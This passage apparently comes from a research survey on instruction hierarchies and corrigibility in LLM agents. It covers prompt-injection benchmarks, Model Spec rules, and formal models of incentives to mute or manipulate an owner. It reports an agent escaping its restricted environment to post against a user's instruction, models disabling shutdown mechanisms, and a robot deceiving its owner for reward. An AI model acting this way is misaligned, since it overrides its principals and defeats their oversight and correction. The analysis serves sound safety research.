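Researchers put the instruction in different parts of this model. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) defines a reward r(u, s) that depends on both the instruction u and the state, which is the reward-only case with partial observation. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the agent receives a goal in words at the start of the episode, and its policy uses the goal along with each observation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) lists a separate set of instructions but writes the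 reward as R(s, a). As written, this reward doesn't depend on the user's request unless the state contains it. The survey has no separate instruction and counts user messages among the inputs an agent receives over time.

The survey's version comes closest to how these agents work, because a user can send another message at any time. But it does not specify how a message differs from any other observation. If the clerk writes "delete the old invoices" and an email contains the same words, the agent observes the same sentence twice, but only the clerk's message should affect its reward.

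### Ranking the speakers

The usual answer is to label each message with its source and rank the sources. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks system messages, which a developer uses to set the rules for a product, above the user's messages, and ranks text from tools, such as search results, last. The paper mainly addresses attacks in which somebody plants instructions in text that a model will read, but the ranking also settles harmless conflicts.

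A lower-ranked instruction is aligned if it fits the higher-ranked ones. If the developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars and the user says "speak in Spanish", the chatbot should do so. If the user tells it to become a gardening assistant, the instruction is misaligned and the chatbot should ignore it or refuse. Wallace and colleagues also count unrelated requests as misaligned, such as asking the chatbot to explain a physics equation.

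They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on aligned and misaligned examples. To make aligned examples, they split a request like "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces and put the pieces at different ranks. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned examples, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. The resulting policy should be instruction-blind toward some instructions and responsive to others, depending on the rest of the text. The training sometimes made the model ignore or refuse harmless requests.

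Wallace and colleagues made the simplifying assumption that every instruction in a tool's output is misaligned. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, show why this is too coarse. Suppose that a developer forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the program only has to report the question, but if the user wants the program to answer them, the question becomes an instruction and the developer's rule matters.

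Their formal model therefore doesn't sort messages into instructions and data in advance. A context C is the sequence of messages so far, each with a rank. A function ψ(m, C) gives the part of message m that works as an instruction in that context, which may be nothing. If I(C) is the set of all these instructions, the active ones are:

A(C) = I(C) without every instruction i that conflicts with some higher-ranked j in I(C)

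A compliant agent has to find the instructions, work out A(C), and then produce a reply or action that follows it.

In the corridor, suppose the manufacturer ranks above the owner and the owner above her guests. The manufacturer has said "never enter the bedroom", the owner says "go to the bedroom" and a guest says "go to the kitchen". The owner's command drops out because it conflicts with the manufacturer's. Under the formula, the guest's command also drops out because it conflicts with the owner's, even though the owner's is no longer active. Only the prohibition remains, and the robot can obey it by standing in the hall. If we instead started with the highest-ranked command and compared each later one only with those still active, the robot would go to the kitchen. We can't tell from the ranking alone which outcome the owner would prefer.

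The active set can take the place of ℓ in the reward-only case, but it contains information that a bare sentence lacks. If ℓ is only the text "go to the bedroom", the policy π(a | s, ℓ) has to respond the same way whether the owner, a guest or a character on television says it. Adding the speaker's name to ℓ separates the first two cases. It doesn't help when the owner tells a friend on the phone, "and then I said, go to the bedroom", because she is the speaker but is only quoting a command.

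### Published rules

OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, handle quotation partly through formatting. The blogger thezvi reports in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that the first version required models to treat quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as untrusted by default, and any instructions in them as information. This works for an email in quotation marks, but a user who pastes in a list of steps and writes "do this" has to override the default.

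The ranking has also gained more levels. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), OpenAI's chain of command now covers root, system, developer and user instructions, and gives tool outputs no authority by default. Anthropic's hierarchy for its model Claude is similar but explicitly not strict.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can override. For example, a user can ask for insulting jokes about herself because her request outranks the default against abuse. Under the October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025), models should obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer.

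OpenAI also tests its models on harmless conflicts. In one test, the developer has set up a chatbot that replies only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three to choose from. The correct reply is one haiku. In the terms of an assistance game, the user's wish is clear, but the chatbot should still not grant it, because the ranking determines whose wishes count and evidence about the user can't.

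### How well models keep to the ranking

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested popular models on 3,538 examples. Every model did much worse when instructions conflicted than when the same kinds of instruction did not.

Newer models do better on average, but they differ widely. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some, the user asks for something that the system message forbids. In others, text from a tool contains an instruction that the user never gave. McCauley and colleagues work for a security company, HiddenLayer, which has a commercial interest in the subject. The table shows how often selected models kept to the higher-ranked instruction, in per cent:

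| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

The models passed an average of 97 to 98 per cent of similar tests without a conflict, so the conflict causes most of the failures. All of these models now have successors, and the best of the models tested already had little room to improve.

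Compliance differed widely between kinds of instruction, which the averages don't show. Models kept to a permitted topic 97 per cent of the time, but obeyed a ban on using any tools only 53 per cent of the time. When text from a tool asked for a change in the format or language of the answer, they resisted only half the time. Compliance with the system message rose from 78 to 93 per cent when the message also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. Models that ranked messages only by their source would not need this reminder.

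The models in these tests only have to compare two ranks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, point out that agents often have to compare more. A group chat has administrators and ordinary members, and a programming agent may read several files of instructions with different authority. Their benchmark numbers each instruction by rank, with up to 12 ranks in one prompt. The conflicts are explicit and harmless, such as whether to indent a program with tabs or spaces.

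The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 per cent. A model passes a task only if it follows every winning instruction. The programming tasks have six of these on average, so a model that followed each one 90 per cent of the time, independently, would pass only 53 per cent. Ranks and conflicts also made the tasks harder. When the researchers added them while keeping the number of winning instructions the same, success fell by 7 to 24 percentage points.

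The models also reacted to small changes in the instructions' ranks that should make no difference, such as changing 82 and 61 to 80 and 63, which leaves the order the same. For five of six models, such changes switched the result on 8 to 17 per cent of the programming tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse. More reasoning helped in some cases. For example, GPT-5.4 passed 15.5 per cent of the programming tasks without reasoning and 60.9 per cent with a lot of it.

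*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites earlier evidence that social cues, such as claims of expertise, influence models more than formal marks of priority. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models and found that some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and others favoured neither.

One model in that study, Llama-3.1-8B, usually followed the user, but its internal activity showed in advance which instruction it would follow. The researchers raised its compliance with the system message from 13 to 53 per cent by adjusting this activity. They tried this on only four conflicts, all about format or style.

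Kariyappa and Suh found a similar gap between detecting a conflict and acting on it. A system message instructed Gemma 4 to answer only in English, and the user later asked for an answer in French. The model kept to English 62 per cent of the time when one unrelated exchange separated the two instructions, but never when eight did. Yet it almost always answered correctly when they asked it directly whether the request conflicted with the rule. In another case, a model's reasoning included the rule that its reply must not contain a certain code word, but the reply contained it.

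They therefore had the same model make a second check, either of the incoming messages or of the finished draft. In the rule-following tests, the better of the two checks removed 81 to 99 per cent of violations, depending on the model. Checking the draft adds time to every reply, including the many that involve no conflict.

### When the same person says something else

The formula for active instructions doesn't determine what to do when two instructions of the same rank conflict. If the owner says "kitchen" and then "bedroom", both instructions stay active, but the robot can't follow both. Rules for language models usually favour the later one. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, gives the order within a rank as explicit before implicit, then later before earlier. Models in the benchmark with 12 ranks are instructed to break ties in the same way.

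What an agent should do can change while its instructions stay the same. *Exploratory Retrieval-Augmented Planning For Continual Embodied Instruction Following* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2025) studies household agents with several standing instructions, such as to open the window whenever it gets hot and to switch off the light whenever somebody watches television. The agent follows all of them at once and keeps checking whether their conditions hold. When the room gets hot, the agent should open the window, but its instructions haven't changed, so the reward-only case still applies if the state includes the temperature. It no longer applies when the owner changes the instructions, for example by saying "leave the window shut from now on".

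The later instruction shouldn't always take precedence, either. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that permission to direct a task need not include permission to change or cancel it. A guest might be allowed to send the robot on an errand but not to cancel one the owner gave it. In an incident that OpenAI reported in 2026, a user told an agent to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent then read instructions in a public code repository to submit contributions there. These instructions came later, but they had no authority over where the agent sent its work. Even so, the agent spent about an hour looking for a way out of its restricted environment, found one, and submitted its results to the repository.

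To model such changes, we need contexts that can change during an episode. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts*, define a dynamic contextual Markov decision process, in which the next context depends on everything that has happened so far:

ℓₜ₊₁ ~ P(ℓ | hₜ), where the history hₜ contains all earlier states, actions and contexts

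In Tennenholtz and colleagues' main application, the context is a user's response to film recommendations, which depends on the films the system has already recommended. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so the researchers study a special case in which the probabilities depend on a weighted sum over past steps. They prove that a learner can handle this case efficiently.

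If the next instruction depends only on the present state, action and instruction, we can return to the paired process of states and instructions. Its dynamics become:

P̄((s′, ℓ′) | (s, ℓ), a) = P(s′ | s, a) · q(ℓ′ | s, ℓ, a)

Here q is the probability that the user's next instruction is ℓ′. In the original corridor, q was 1 if ℓ′ was the old instruction and 0 otherwise, so the process was two separate corridors. When the user changes the instruction, the robot moves from one corridor to the other.

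The possibility that an instruction will change can alter the best policy, even if the robot already knows how to follow each command. Suppose the owner says "kitchen" but will make her final decision one step later, and chooses the bedroom half the time. A robot that sets off at once has an 80 per cent chance of ending the episode before she decides, and is then right half the time. Its value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.976, or 0.576. Waiting one step instead gives a value of 0.9 × 0.976, or 0.878. Waiting is never the best action under a fixed command, so combining the best policies for "kitchen" and "bedroom" no longer gives the best policy.

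### Muting the microphone

If the robot can receive a second command, it may gain from preventing that command. Turner and colleagues raised this possibility with their theorem about keeping options open. It doesn't exist in the reward-only case because the instruction never changes.

Suppose the owner names a room and then, with probability 0.5, changes to the other room before the robot moves. The robot always goes to the room in the last command it heard. Before she has a chance to change her mind, it can mute its microphone at a cost of 0.05. Whether this pays depends on which command the reward counts:

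| The reward counts | Listening | Muting |
|---|---|---|
| The first command | 0.488 | 0.926 |
| The latest command | 0.976 | 0.438 |
| The latest command the robot heard | 0.976 | 0.926 |

If the reward depends on the first command, a listening robot goes to the wrong room whenever the owner changes her mind, so it earns 0.5 × 0.976 = 0.488. A muted robot always goes to the room she named first and earns 0.976 − 0.05 = 0.926. Fixing the reward at the start of the episode, as in the reward-only case, therefore gives this robot a strong incentive to stop listening.

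If the latest command counts, listening has the higher value. But this can change if the reward depends on what the robot recorded rather than what the owner said. Suppose the floor on the way to the bedroom is waxed, so that a trip there is worth only 0.526. The owner says "kitchen" first and may change to "bedroom". If the reward counts only the commands the robot heard, listening is worth the average of 0.976 and 0.526, or 0.751, while muting the microphone is worth 0.926. The robot therefore mutes it to avoid hearing the harder command. A program that computes the reward from the agent's own log would create this incentive.

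If the reward counts what the owner really said, the robot no longer has this reason to block her, but it still has a reason to influence her. Suppose she says "bedroom" first and changes to "kitchen" half the time. Listening is again worth 0.751. If the robot can persuade her to choose the kitchen, at a penalty of 0.05, it earns 0.926. It earns the same reward whether it truthfully warns her about the wax, for which she might be grateful, or falsely tells her that the bedroom is on fire.

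Language-model agents can easily influence users because they write to them. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues assume that only tool use, not text, can change the state of the environment. This is reasonable if the state is a mailbox, but not if it includes what the user will ask for next, because the agent's text can change that. Their model leaves out this influence.

Some evidence suggests that language-model agents block instructions in practice. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave several models simple tasks in an environment that was due to shut down before they finished. Some models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when instructed not to interfere with it. The frequency depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. The experiment doesn't show that these models calculated the value of finishing,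 as the corridor robot does. They may have given the task more weight than the rule about shutdown, which would be another failure to rank instructions correctly.

### Making the robot indifferent

One proposed repair pays the robot for whatever it loses when somebody changes its instruction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) analyse this idea, utility indifference, in *Corrigibility*. Their example is an agent with a shutdown button, where pressing the button changes the instruction from "do your task" to "shut down". Let V_first(a) and V_latest(a) be the best values the agent can expect under each instruction after an early action a, such as muting the microphone. The agent's reward is then:

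- the reward for the first instruction, if nobody changes it;
- the reward for the latest instruction plus V_first(a) − V_latest(a), if somebody does.

Suppose the floor is still waxed and the owner first says "bedroom" but may change to "kitchen". If she does, the correction is 0.526 − 0.976 = −0.45, which exactly cancels what the robot gains from the easier trip. The robot's expected value is therefore 0.526 whether or not she changes her mind. Muting the microphone or trying to influence her would reduce that value by 0.05, so the robot does neither. Once she has changed the instruction, the correction is fixed, and the robot does best by going to the kitchen.

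But the robot also has no reason to keep the microphone working. If the microphone fails and a repair costs 0.01, the robot will leave it broken, because the robot gains nothing from hearing the owner. Soares and colleagues raise the same problem for agents that build other agents. A robot that sends a second robot in its place has no reason to give the second one a microphone.

The robot also plans as if the owner will never change her command. Suppose it can lay a mat that makes the route to the bedroom as safe as the route to the kitchen but blocks the kitchen door. The mat raises V_first from 0.526 to 0.976, so the robot lays it. If the owner then asks for the kitchen, the correction makes up for the whole loss, but the robot can't get there. When value is measured by her latest command, the mat lowers it from 0.751 to 0.488.

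*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses such incentives with causal diagrams, where arrows show which variables influence which others, including the agent's decision and its reward. An agent can have a reason to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that variable to its reward. When the latest command determines the reward, such a path runs from the robot's words to the owner's next command and then to the reward.

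They cut this path by having the agent judge its plans by its current objective, which is already settled when it decides. The result depends on whether the agent's plans account for later commands. In both cases, the robot expects 0.926 from muting. A robot that correctly predicts it will obey a later command expects 0.488 from listening, so it mutes. A robot that plans as if it will follow the current command to the end expects 0.976 from listening, so it leaves the microphone on. When the owner changes her mind, it adopts the new command and plans again.

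The second robot has no reason to block or influence its owner, but only because it predicts its own behaviour incorrectly. It has the same defects as the indifferent robot. It would lay the mat, since it doesn't expect to need the kitchen door, and it wouldn't spend resources repairing the microphone. The robot that predicts its own behaviour correctly can prepare for a change of command, but it also knows how to prevent one.

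Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove only the path through the part of the world that the agent should not try to control. In the corridor example, that part is the owner's mind. The designer scores each action by the commands the owner would have given if the robot had not influenced her. Talking her into the kitchen then loses the robot 0.05 and gains it nothing, because the score is still based on her wanting the bedroom half the time. The robot also leaves the mat alone, because the other half still counts towards its score, and it gives up reward for the repair because it still benefits from hearing her.

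This repair requires much more knowledge than the others, because somebody has to estimate what the owner would have said to a robot that left her alone. That is hard for a single command and much harder for a long conversation. The method also removes the reward for all influence, including helpful influence. A robot that warns its owner about the wax gets no reward for the warning, even if she would have chosen the kitchen had she known. The robot can also still influence her by accident, because the method gives it no reason to avoid changing her mind.
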